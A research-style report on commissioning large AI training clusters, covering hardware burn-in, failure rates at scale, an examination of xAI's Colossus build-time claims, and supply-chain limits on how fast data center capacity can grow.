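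4. Single-chip and single-machine stress tests. Each GPU multiplies large matrices for hours while the operator watches for errors, heat and slow results. Imbue had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of its machines.
5. Link tests. Every network connection carries as much data as it can. Imbue's network had about 10,000 links, and its top level turned out to have the wrong wiring, which split it into eight separate networks. After rewiring, Imbue pushed most ports past 97% of their capacity at once. Some switches crashed, and technicians disabled or repaired the ports that failed.
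6. Collective-communication tests. In training, thousands of GPUs constantly combine their results, for example by adding up the same list of numbers from every chip. This can stall even if each link works alone. Imbue's test for random stalls could take 12 to 24 hours to find one.
7. Trial training. The operator trains a real model and compares its speed with a known result. NVIDIA's automated tests start with one rack, move to several, and include a run of its own language model.

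Operators can do the early steps on every machine at once, so doubling the cluster doesn't double the time if there are enough technicians. The network tests depend on more parts working together. A 12- to 24-hour test can also fail near the end, and then the operator must make a repair and start again.

Imbue's problems weren't unusual. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the team that trained the OLMo 2 language models had to fix badly seated cables and machines listed in the wrong order in the communication software. After burn-in, the team's two clusters were about equally reliable.

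A machine can pass burn-in and still perform poorly. *Guard* (2026) describes "grey nodes", machines that pass the standard tests but run slowly in real training. Because the chips work in lockstep, one slow machine delays the rest.

Microsoft found a similar problem in its Azure cloud, where tests flagged 10.36% of machines as defective over about two years (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *SuperBench*). Manufacturers had already tested this hardware, but mostly one part at a time. Some NVIDIA A100 GPUs, for example, slowed down only when they computed and communicated at the same time. Local conditions also mattered, as data centers in the tropics had 35 times as many faulty network links as those at higher latitudes.

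No test program can cover everything. When Microsoft ran six common workloads on machines that had slowed down, 21.5% of the machines were slow on only one workload.

### Why new parts fail most at the start

Some new parts have hidden flaws, such as a weak solder joint or a cable that came loose during shipping, and these parts fail quickly under load. Once technicians replace them, the remaining parts fail much less often until they start to wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve because a graph of the failure rate starts high, drops and stays flat, then rises again.

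Suppose 20 of 1,000 new machines have a flaw that makes them fail after an average of 100 hours under load, while sound machines last an average of 50,000 hours. The table gives the expected number of failures, assuming technicians replace each failed machine with a sound one.

| Burn-in so far | Flawed machines left | Failures in the next 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14.6 |
| 1 week | 3.7 | 4.3 |
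| 2 weeks | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 weeks | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The first week of burn-in removes most of the flaws, and the third and fourth weeks remove almost none. If flaws follow this pattern, an operator who burns in for a month gives up computing time for little benefit.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes an older study of about 100,000 disk drives, in which replacement rates rose steadily with age and early wear-out mattered more than early failures. Disk drives have moving parts, so they may be a poor guide to GPU failures.

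Repairs don't always work. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines with the newest hardware break each week, but a few bad machines account for many of the failures because they keep breaking until someone fixes them properly. Imbue therefore built up a "golden" set of machines that had proved reliable. In one Azure cluster, the average time between incidents fell from 719 hours after a machine's first incident to 152 hours after its 20th. Part of that drop is a selection effect, since only unreliable machines reach 20 incidents.

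A new type of chip adds problems that burn-in can't remove, because nobody knows its failure modes yet. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of accelerators so new that many faults had no error code. At first, with more than 1,600 accelerators in use, the cluster had 5.52 disruptions a day. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training began. Testing each machine before a job could use it, along with faster fault detection and repair, raised effective utilization to 94%, 7.9 times the starting level, which implies that it started at about 12%.

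### How often a large job stops

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole job. If each of N chips causes an interruption every M hours on average, the job stops every M/N hours.

Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is an average of one interruption per GPU every 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 30 minutes. If failures are independent, the chance of running for an hour without one is 72% on Llama 3's cluster and 14% on the larger one.

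The next table applies this method to newer runs. The Meta figure is based on the 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers reported in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), assuming eight GPUs per server. The Beam figure is based on 103 recoveries over the 20.2 days when the cluster was available for the run, as reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection.

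| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Hours per GPU | Implied time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 28,900 | 17 minutes |
| Microsoft's new accelerators, at first | over 1,600 | 4.3 hours | about 7,000 | 4 minutes |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft counted disruptions across a cluster rather than in one job. Software faults and maintenance also stop jobs, and they don't necessarily increase in proportion to the number of chips. In Meta's job, 78% of interruptions came from hardware.

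Meta estimates that 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes, a much higher failure rate than its 32,000-GPU job implies. A cluster that size spans several buildings, which may explain part of the gap. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that network links alone could cause a failure every half hour on 100,000 GPUs, even if each link lasted five years on average.

Recovery also takes longer on a big cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full recovery took up to 10 minutes. If the job stops every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover, it trains for only 8 of them, or 44% of the time. On 32,000 GPUs, the same approach kept the job training 95% to 97% of the time.

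Meta's solution is to divide the job into groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue without it. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. Better burn-in would also help, but failures would still be frequent at this scale. Even if burn-in doubled the time between failures to 36 minutes, a job that needed 10 minutes to recover would train for only 72% of the time.

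### Rack-scale systems in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs through a copper backplane, so they work almost like one machine. This makes the rack harder to test. If each GPU and its connections have a 99.9% chance of being free of faults, an eight-GPU server has a 99% chance and a 72-GPU rack only 93%.

In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. The backplane was still unreliable after a long burn-in, and the tools for diagnosing it were poor. Patel and Nishball expected rapid improvement, and the Beam report suggests that it happened. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs in GB300 racks, the next version. The system automatically resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures. One fault took down several racks at once,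 but the run lost only about 7% of one batch of training data.

Reflection puts every new or repaired machine through a 2 to 2.5 hour acceptance test, with extra rack-level tests for GB300 clusters. The test is much shorter than the weeks-long burn-in example, and Reflection relies on constant monitoring to catch what it misses.

Testing a single new rack can be very quick. CoreWeave announced on June 1, 2026 that it had brought up and validated the first Vera Rubin rack at a cloud provider. Mentat's *Six hours off the truck* reports that a Dell truck had delivered the rack the day before and that it passed NVIDIA's diagnostics in about six and a half hours. The article also mentions a required validation run of 147 hours, a little over six days, which can't have finished before the announcement.

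Server makers also use level numbers for computers, but these are unrelated to commissioning levels L1 to L5. L11 means that one rack works and L12 means that a whole cluster works, according to PulseAugur's *SemiAnalysis explains L11 diags for server rack readiness*. CoreWeave's announcement therefore covers roughly L11.

### Three meanings of "operational"

Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power and others when its computers come online. For AI training there is also a later stage, when the cluster works reliably enough to be useful.

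| Meaning | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Powered on | Equipment on the site draws electricity | Most of the racks, and all the network tests |
| First job | Some chips have run a program together | The rest of the cluster, and any guarantee that the job lasts an hour |
| Productive training | The cluster spends most of its time on progress it keeps | Full speed, and perhaps further phases |

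These stages can be months apart. Microsoft's new accelerators went into service by April 2025 but could not sustain a 79-hour training run until July. The 19 days that xAI claims for Colossus end at the first job, and Epoch AI's 150-day default ends at the first sign of operation, so neither figure shows when training became productive.

The best measure of productive training is goodput, the share of a run's total time spent on progress that is not later lost. Beam's goodput was 77% over 21.9 days, and about 8 percentage points of the loss came from lending the cluster to other work. After a planned relaunch that adjusted the alarms, how progress was saved and how bad hardware was detected, goodput rose to 92% for the last 3.4 days.

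Even goodput overstates performance, because a job runs slowly after each restart. Beam's job usually took 10 minutes to resume and another 34 to reach 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. NVIDIA describes a customer's GB200 system that ran without obvious faults but took 12% to 14% longer per training step than it should have. Checking only that the computers were on would have missed this slowdown, which was caused by the way the customer had set up its virtual machines.

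### Handing over in phases

A developer can test and hand over a campus one block at a time or wait until everything is ready. Suppose eight identical buildings become ready two months apart. If all of them wait for the last, the first sits idle for 14 months, the second for 12, and so on. The total is 56 building-months, equal to seven months of computing by the whole campus.

Small blocks also reveal design mistakes sooner, so engineers can correct them in the first building before crews repeat them in the others. ASHRAE reports that handovers in smaller blocks are becoming more common, although they are harder to schedule and need much closer coordination between the construction and testing teams.

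Computers can also be brought into use in stages. Imbue ran training jobs on 100 to 200 machines while it was still repairing the network, and gradually learned which parts were reliable. But the jobs kept switching network links, which made faults harder to trace. Updating only half the cluster's firmware could also corrupt the software that managed the network, so a cluster that grows in stages has to keep firmware consistent across its old and new parts.

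Shared systems are the main reason to wait. If several buildings depend on one substation or gas plant, engineers can't cut its power for an L5 test without shutting down the buildings already in use. They can reduce the problem by testing the shared equipment at full load before the first building opens, but they then have to rent enough load banks for the whole campus. Otherwise they have to schedule an outage for every new block or leave the complete system untested.

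Phased handover is usually better for training, because a job can restart after a planned outage and 56 building-months is a lot of computing to lose. A site that serves customers around the clock has more reason to finish the shared systems first.

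## Record build times and what they covered

The best-known speed records belong to Colossus 1, xAI's first cluster in Memphis. xAI and its suppliers say that it took 122 days to build, 19 days to go from the first rack to training, and 92 days to double to 200,000 GPUs. The three periods start at different points, and each excludes earlier work.

| Claim | Who made it | Start | Finish | Already in place |
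|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Elon Musk, September 2024 | Not stated; about May 3, 2024 by counting back | 100,000 GPUs "online" | A factory with power feeds and gas and water mains |
| 19 days | Musk, July 2024, and later NVIDIA | First rack on the floor | First training job, on part of the cluster | A hall with power and cooling |
| 92 days | xAI, by February 2025 | Not stated | 200,000 GPUs | A working cluster with its network, generators and crews |

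### The 122 days

On September 2, 2024, Musk wrote that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online over the weekend and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*). Counting back 122 days gives a start date of May 3, and the timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* also starts in May.

The building was much older. Electrolux made appliances there until 2022, and the property firm Phoenix Investors bought it in December 2023 for $35 million, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. Phoenix Investors (2023) advertised 785,000 square feet with heavy power feeds, a cooling tower, wastewater treatment and ceilings up to 40 feet high. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) is therefore wrong to say that xAI built the cluster "from scratch". SpaceX, which bought xAI in early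 2026, describes it in its 2026 stock market filing, the *S-1/A*, as a conversion of an existing factory's shell.

xAI compares its four months with the 24 months that others had quoted. Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, gives 18 to 24 months and says the quotes were for new construction. It is fairer to compare the conversion with fit-out and testing alone, which take about 13.5 months for a 50 MW building in SemiAnalysis's conventional schedule. By that measure xAI was still more than three times as fast, on a larger site.

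Sources disagree about when the project began:

- Ritter and Kirk (2025), in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, report that xAI had leased the factory by March 2024.
- Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site.
- Hetzner says xAI chose Memphis only in June, and CoStar News (2026) says xAI has occupied the site since June.

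June can't be the start date, because xAI already had a lease and a road by then. June is probably when the public learned of the project. Musk's post came 131 days after the road, so his figure of 122 days is a reasonable count of the construction time. Counting from the end of March, when xAI certainly had the lease, gives 155 days.

The completion date is harder to confirm. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. Each rack held 64 GPUs, so xAI would have had to bring about 53 racks a day into service for 22 days. That is possible with enough crews, but Epoch AI's August figure may be too low, or some GPUs may not have been running when Musk posted.

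Kennedy toured the site later in the year and found four halls running, each with 25,000 GPUs (*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, 2024). Supermicro, which made the servers, paid for the article. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the facility still wasn't fully online. Both accounts can be true, because by then xAI was installing another 100,000 GPUs and waiting for grid power.

### 19 days against four years

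Musk said in July 2024 that xAI had needed only 19 days "from getting hardware to beginning training", according to The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*. NVIDIA (2024) later gave the same start and end points. But in July the site can't have had many more than the 25,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted on August 11. The 19 days therefore cover only the first part of the 100,000-GPU cluster. Training began by July 31 at the latest, so the first rack arrived by July 12 and the full cluster took at least 52 days.

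The comparison between 19 days and four years comes from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in a podcast interview that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working after delivery. He also said the 19 days began when "we decided to go", which contradicts NVIDIA's press release. Klotz's *Elon Musk set up 100,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 19 days* repeated the idea that xAI went from concept to training in that time. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* points out that the 19 days cover only the time from hardware setup to first use.

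Three of Huang's four years are for planning, which the 19 days exclude. The remaining year runs until the whole machine works, while the 19 days end at a first job. Comparing that year with the 52 days or more that xAI needed for all 100,000 GPUs gives a speedup of at most seven times, rather than the 77 times that Huang's comparison implies.

A short installation time also means little unless the size of the machine is known. The Stack notes that the chip company Cerebras had its Andromeda supercomputer running in three days in 2022, but Andromeda has only 16 large servers.

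### The 92 days

xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Added to the first 122 days, that makes 214, yet xAI's own timeline has 276 days between groundbreaking and reaching full scale in February 2025. The company doesn't explain the other 62 days.

The 92 days probably leave out preparation. If they ended on day 276, around February 3, they began around November 3, but NVIDIA had already announced on October 28 that the doubling was in progress. The 92 days could instead have run from September 2 to early December, ending with the new GPUs installed but short of electricity. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 GPUs to February 17, 168 days after Musk declared the first 100,000 online.

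xAI's website describes all the GPUs at the site as H100s, but Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The website also puts 180,000 GPUs in a single cluster. In February, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, so the largest known job used at least three quarters of the site's GPUs.

### Chips installed and power available

MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a set of slides from the Memphis utility, reports that the factory's substation could supply only 8 MW of grid power immediately and was due to supply 50 MW by August 1, 2024. A new 150 MW substation would follow in 2025. Buntz puts the initial supply at 15 MW.

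The table sets Epoch AI's estimates of the computers against that supply. The later grid figures come from a 2025 update by MLGW and from Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*

| Date | Event | H100-equivalents | IT power | Grid power available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Phoenix buys the factory | 0 | 0 | – |
| By March 2024 | xAI leases it | 0 | 0 | 8 MW |
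| April 24, 2024 | First visible construction | 0 | 0 | 8 MW |
| August 11, 2024 | Part of the first cluster running | 25,000 | 35 MW | 8 to 50 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | Musk declares the cluster online | 100,000 | 139 MW | 8 to 50 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 GPUs | 200,000 | 278 MW | 8 to 50 MW |
| By May 2025 | New substation in service | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 30,000 newer GPUs added | 276,000 | 340 MW | 150 MW |
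| September 17, 2025 | Cooling partly removed | 209,000 | 268 MW | 150 MW |
| February 11, 2026 | Another substation connected | 276,000 | 340 MW | up to 300 MW |

In September 2024, the computers alone could draw almost three times the maximum power the utility had planned to supply, and generators made up the difference. Cleanview reports that the first mobile generators arrived four months before the cluster started, so xAI was bringing in its own power from about the first day of construction.

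At Epoch AI's usual ratio, the 50 MW would have been enough for about 36 MW of computers, which is close to its estimate for August 11. The first 25,000 GPUs may therefore have needed little generator power if the utility delivered the upgrade on time, but the later ones needed a great deal of it.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved xAI's power agreement only in November 2024, two months after the cluster went online. Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that xAI had promised to install batteries and to cut its load within 30 minutes when asked. Another Fortune article (2025) reports that in January 2025 the head of the utility said it was uncertain "when or if" xAI's second 150 MW would arrive.

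Colossus 1 reached its full size in July 2025, 15 months after construction began, and had its permanent cooling and grid connections by February 2026, after almost 22 months. The part built in 122 days was enough for xAI to start work on its next model, Grok 3. Musk had hoped to release Grok 3 in December 2024, but it came out in February 2025.

### What made it fast, and who can copy it

| Factor | What xAI did | Who can copy it |
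|---|---|---|
| Existing building | Leased a large empty factory | Anyone who finds one with enough space, water and gas |
| Chips | Took GPUs already delivered to Tesla | Almost nobody |
| Temporary power | Rented gas generators | Anyone, while rental machines last |
| Temporary cooling | Leased a quarter of US mobile cooling capacity | At most three others at a time, on this scale |
| Parallel work | Fitted out several halls at once, with suppliers' experts on site | Large builders with enough electricians |
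| Money | Spent about $5.3 billion on the first 100,000 GPUs, by Epoch AI's estimate | Companies with very rich backers |
| Accepted risk | Opened without a permanent grid supply | Companies that can tolerate idle chips and lawsuits |

The factory and the temporary power probably mattered most, because the schedule no longer depended on constructing a building or waiting for the utility. Without them, the diverted chips would have sat in storage. Tesla's chips still helped in 2024, when Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all competing for H100s. Musk ran both Tesla and xAI, so he could move chips between them, but Tesla then had to wait for replacements.

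Renting generators gets harder as more companies do it. By September 2025, xAI was using about 400 MW of the 600 MW of gas turbines owned by the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure and made up 67% of its order book, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Solaris still had about 425 MW open for contracts that month, including machines that hadn't been delivered yet.

Removing temporary equipment can also reduce a data center's computing capacity. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of its air-cooled chillers before the large cooling towers replacing them were ready. Epoch AI estimates that this cut usable computing capacity by about a quarter until early November.

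Some problems showed up only once the GPUs were running. Besides the power swings that xAI's batteries had to absorb, Buntz describes mismatched firmware, tangled network cables and random memory errors. xAI could work this way because it was its own customer and, unlike a company serving outside customers, didn't have to guarantee service from the first day.

Most companies could not afford to copy xAI's project. The first 100,000 GPUs and their building would have used up nearly all of the $6 billion that xAI raised in May 2024.

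### Whether xAI could do it again

Colossus 2 is the best test of whether xAI could repeat the speed of Colossus 1. xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis on March 7, 2025. By August 22, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW. They wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

After six months, xAI had cooling but not a working cluster. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* described this as 200 MW "up and running". Images from September 8 in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) show that the gas turbines across the state line weren't fully connected. The first 110,000 GPUs were running by about October 19, 233 days after land clearing.

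That is still much faster than Abilene, which reached a similar computing capacity in late December 2025, according to Epoch AI, about 19 months after its own land clearing. Even with 8.5 months subtracted from Abilene's time for building its shells, xAI was almost three months faster.

xAI also kept up its earlier pace. Colossus 1 went from first construction to 139 MW of IT power in 131 days and Colossus 2 to 239 MW in 233 days, which is about 1 MW a day both times. Amazon's New Carlisle campus managed about 0.8 MW a day on bare land, because it opened with far more capacity at once. So xAI's advantage is largest for the first cluster and smaller for total capacity.

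Growth after the first cluster was uneven:

| Date | IT power at Colossus 2 | Months after land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 8 |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 10.5 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 13 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 15.5 |
| November 6, 2026 | 946 MW | 20 |

Bisnow reported in 2025 that a gigawatt might follow the first 200 MW within three months, but getting close took about eight. Bisnow had also misread its source, in which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Solaris expected to have 1.1 GW of turbines running for xAI only by the second quarter of 2027. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figure to 1,246 MW, either because part of the third building had opened or because it had revised the estimate.

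Between October and June the site added about 3 MW a day, three times its earlier pace. The power plant, batteries and crews were already on site, and the chillers could follow a design that had worked. These advantages are a reason to treat expansion records separately from first-cluster records, at xAI and elsewhere.

### A checklist for record claims

SpaceX has since claimed in its filing that Colossus 2's first cluster came online in 91 days, "even faster" than Colossus 1's, and a second cluster in 64 days. The table covers eight questions about the 91-day claim.

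| Question | The 91-day claim |
|---|---|
| What event starts the count? | Not stated |
| What event ends it? | The cluster coming "online", with no date and no mention of a training job |
| How much was finished by then? | About 110,000 GPUs and 210 MW, roughly what satellite images suggest |
| What was already there? | A warehouse, which the passage with the claim doesn't mention |
| What had the builder bought or rented earlier? | At least 119 chillers and a fleet of rented turbines |
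| Was there enough power for all the chips? | Probably only after the turbines were connected, between September 8 and October 19 |
| Who says so, and can anyone check? | The owner, in a filing to investors; images support the size but not the 91 days |
| Is the comparison like for like? | No: SpaceX uses a two-year benchmark for a 100 MW site on bare land |

The missing start date matters most. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20, and Musk posted a picture of installed racks that month, so the 91 days probably start around when the first racks arrived, almost five months after land clearing. The 122 days at Colossus 1 are counted from the start of construction. Counted that way, Colossus 2's first cluster took 233 days, which is longer than Colossus 1 took, though the cluster was much larger.

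## How fast total capacity can grow

xAI built the Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, but that alone doesn't show that the world could add computing capacity several times faster than it does now. For that to follow, shorter build times would have to produce faster growth, and all builders would need to get, at the same time, the equipment, crews, electricity, chips and money that xAI got.

Shorter build times raise capacity once, but don't make it grow faster year after year. Suppose developers start 10 GW of projects a year and each project takes two years, so 20 GW is under construction at any time and 10 GW opens each year. If every build suddenly took four months, about 17 GW would open early. After that, 10 GW a year would open, as before. Developers have to start more projects to open more each year.

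Construction also takes up less than half of development time. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts development time at 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, including 3 years before construction, and at 8.4 years for other developers, including 5.7 years before construction. If the four companies cut construction from 2.3 years to four months, their total development time would fall by only 37%.

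### Whether everyone could build like xAI

The weakest premise is that builders can get enough equipment. There is enough mobile cooling to rent for at most a few builders on xAI's scale, and permanent equipment is also hard to get quickly. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that several major manufacturers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. The quoted wait for one part of large transformers, a bushing for the device that adjusts the voltage, is now three to five years.

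Crews would also be in short supply. SynMax counts about 11 GW of US data center capacity added in 2025. At 1,800 to 4,000 electrician-hours per megawatt, that took the equivalent of 10,000 to 22,000 electricians working for a year. Adding four times as much in a year would take 40,000 to 88,000. Factory-built modules would reduce the number needed, but the module factories have backlogs too.

BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. Any demand beyond that has to run on its own power plant, at least for a while.

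Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Redirecting chips from Tesla sped up Colossus 1 but did not increase the world's supply.

The premise that has held up best so far is that money will be available. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expected the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators to invest nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. But in June Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their savings.

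The argument therefore works for one rich builder at a time but not for the world.

### How many orders growth requires

If deliveries grow by a factor of G each year and the lead time is L years, today's orders must equal the deliveries L years from now, which are G^L times today's deliveries. For example, if deliveries double every year and the lead time is 128 weeks (2.46 years), orders must be 2^2.46, or about 5.5, times current deliveries.

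The table gives the same multiple for other growth rates and lead times.

| Yearly growth in deliveries | 30 weeks (small transformers) | 100 weeks (large generators) | 128 weeks (power transformers) | 5 years (large gas turbines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 19 |
| 100% (doubling) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 32 |

In the 128-week doubling case, the backlog would equal about 6.5 years of current output. The factories could clear it in 128 weeks only if their output kept doubling. If output stayed flat, the wait would grow to about 6.5 years.

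The formula applies to data center orders, not to a factory's whole output, so data centers can also grow by taking equipment from other buyers. They account for about 20% of the gas turbine capacity that GE Vernova has under contract. Even if GE Vernova never expanded production, that share could double twice, to 80%, leaving utilities and other industries with a quarter of what they get now.

Equipment already ordered largely determines how much capacity can open in the next two years. A developer who decides to build more can still buy someone else's place in the queue, rent generators, use Chinese suppliers or choose smaller machines, but each of these options has limits. Beyond two years, growth depends on factory expansion, which Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate takes two to three years.

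Lead times would also delay a slowdown. If AI companies stopped ordering equipment tomorrow, it would keep arriving until 2029 unless they cancelled existing orders.

### Growth trends and why they differ

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates, which news reports easily confuse.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest single site, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
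| IT power of the largest single site, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold so far, in 2025 | about 7.5 months | 3 times |

Computing grows faster than power because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. The growth factors in the first two rows, 3.3 and 2.3, have a ratio of 1.43, so better chips explain nearly the whole gap between them.

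The seven-month figure is uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates of the sites 1,000 times, annual growth was mostly between 2.3x and 5.1x. The original fit also included a record at Prometheus that Epoch AI has since revised down. Without Prometheus, the record still doubled about every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in late November 2026.

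The size of the largest site may now stop increasing for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the largest site's power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's current 1,246 MW, it would reach about 4,300 MW by May 2028. The largest planned size in Epoch AI's November ranking is 2,263 MW, for Fairwater Wisconsin. A campus may expand faster than currently planned, but a site that takes two years to build would already have to be under construction to be ready by May 2028.

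The last two rows differ because one measures what manufacturers add each quarter and the other measures the total. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and that their growth then slowed to about 2.5 times a year. The total's growth is still slowing toward that rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the total tripled that year, so they sold about 13.5 million of them in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will grow 2.7 times in 2026, to 54 million, and 2.6 times in 2027, to 138 million. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported growth of 2.6 times over the latest year.

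### Gigawatts built and under construction

Chip sales show how much computing capacity companies want to run, but companies can run it only if enough gigawatts of data centers open. Counts of how many gigawatts are opening vary a lot.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) relies on satellite images. S&P Global (2026) publishes its subsidiary 451 Research's estimates of the grid power that utilities supply to data centers, including crypto mines. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives figures from Sightline Climate, which tracks sites above 50 MW.

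| Measure | Region | Gigawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2025 | US | about 11 | SynMax |
| Growth in grid power supplied in 2025 | US | about 13 | S&P Global |
| Opened in 2025 | World | nearly 6 | Axios |
| IT power under construction, September 2025 | US | 15.9 | Arnold |
| IT power under construction, September 2025 | World | 23.1 | Arnold |
| Likely to open in 2026, as of April | US | about 10 | SynMax |

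Sightline's worldwide figure is lower than the two US figures, probably because its tracker covers only large projects announced since 2024, and many sites that opened in 2025 were announced earlier. The other US figures are reasonably consistent. If facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, 15.9 GW of IT power is 19 to 22 GW of facility power. That is just under two years of openings at the 2025 rate, which matches a build time of about two years.

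Data center construction doesn't seem to match chip sales for 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If new chips do 40% more work per watt than older ones, chips sold in 2025 account for about 18 GW of that. Chips sold in 2026 would need about 32 GW, because the computing capacity added each year grows 2.5 times while efficiency improves 1.4 times. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the US, so the US would need about 13 GW for the chips sold in 2025 and 23 GW for those sold in 2026.

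The 2025 figure is close to SynMax's 11 GW, but the 2026 figure is more than twice its forecast.

Several things could narrow the gap. Chips take a few months to install, and allowing a quarter for installation lowers the 23 GW to about 20 GW. Some chips replace older servers in existing halls, as at Meta. SynMax's forecast dates from April and may be too low, since a fast builder could have started a site after that and finished it within the year. If these don't explain the whole gap, some chips are waiting for buildings.

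### The claim that half of projects are delayed or canceled

Sightline Climate (2026) reported in February that developers had scheduled at least 16 GW of capacity to open worldwide that year, across about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had no visible progress. Sightline concluded that 30% to 50% of the capacity was unlikely to open that year.

The claim became broader as others repeated it. According to Futurism (2026), Bloomberg applied it to the US in April and added cancellations. Tom's Hardware then reported in a headline that half of planned US projects had already been delayed or canceled, although the original claim was a forecast about one year's openings. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the same counts to a recent outlook from Currence, which is Sightline's new name.

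Sightline had found only nine cancellations by February. Its analyst Olivia Wang said delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers (Latitude Media, *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, 2026).

The other counts use different definitions of "planned". CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites a figure from Wood Mackenzie, and Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* cites one from Currence, which they run.

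| Source | What counts as planned | Finding | Forecast or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 30% to 50% will be late | Forecast |
| Latitude Media | 110 projects due in 2025 | 26% were late | Outcome |
| SynMax | More than 30 GW that developers said would open in 2026 | About 10 GW will open | Forecast |
| CleanTechnica | All 241 GW of disclosed capacity | 33% is under active development | Current status |
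| Zou and Taylor | All announced US capacity | About half will never be built | Forecast |

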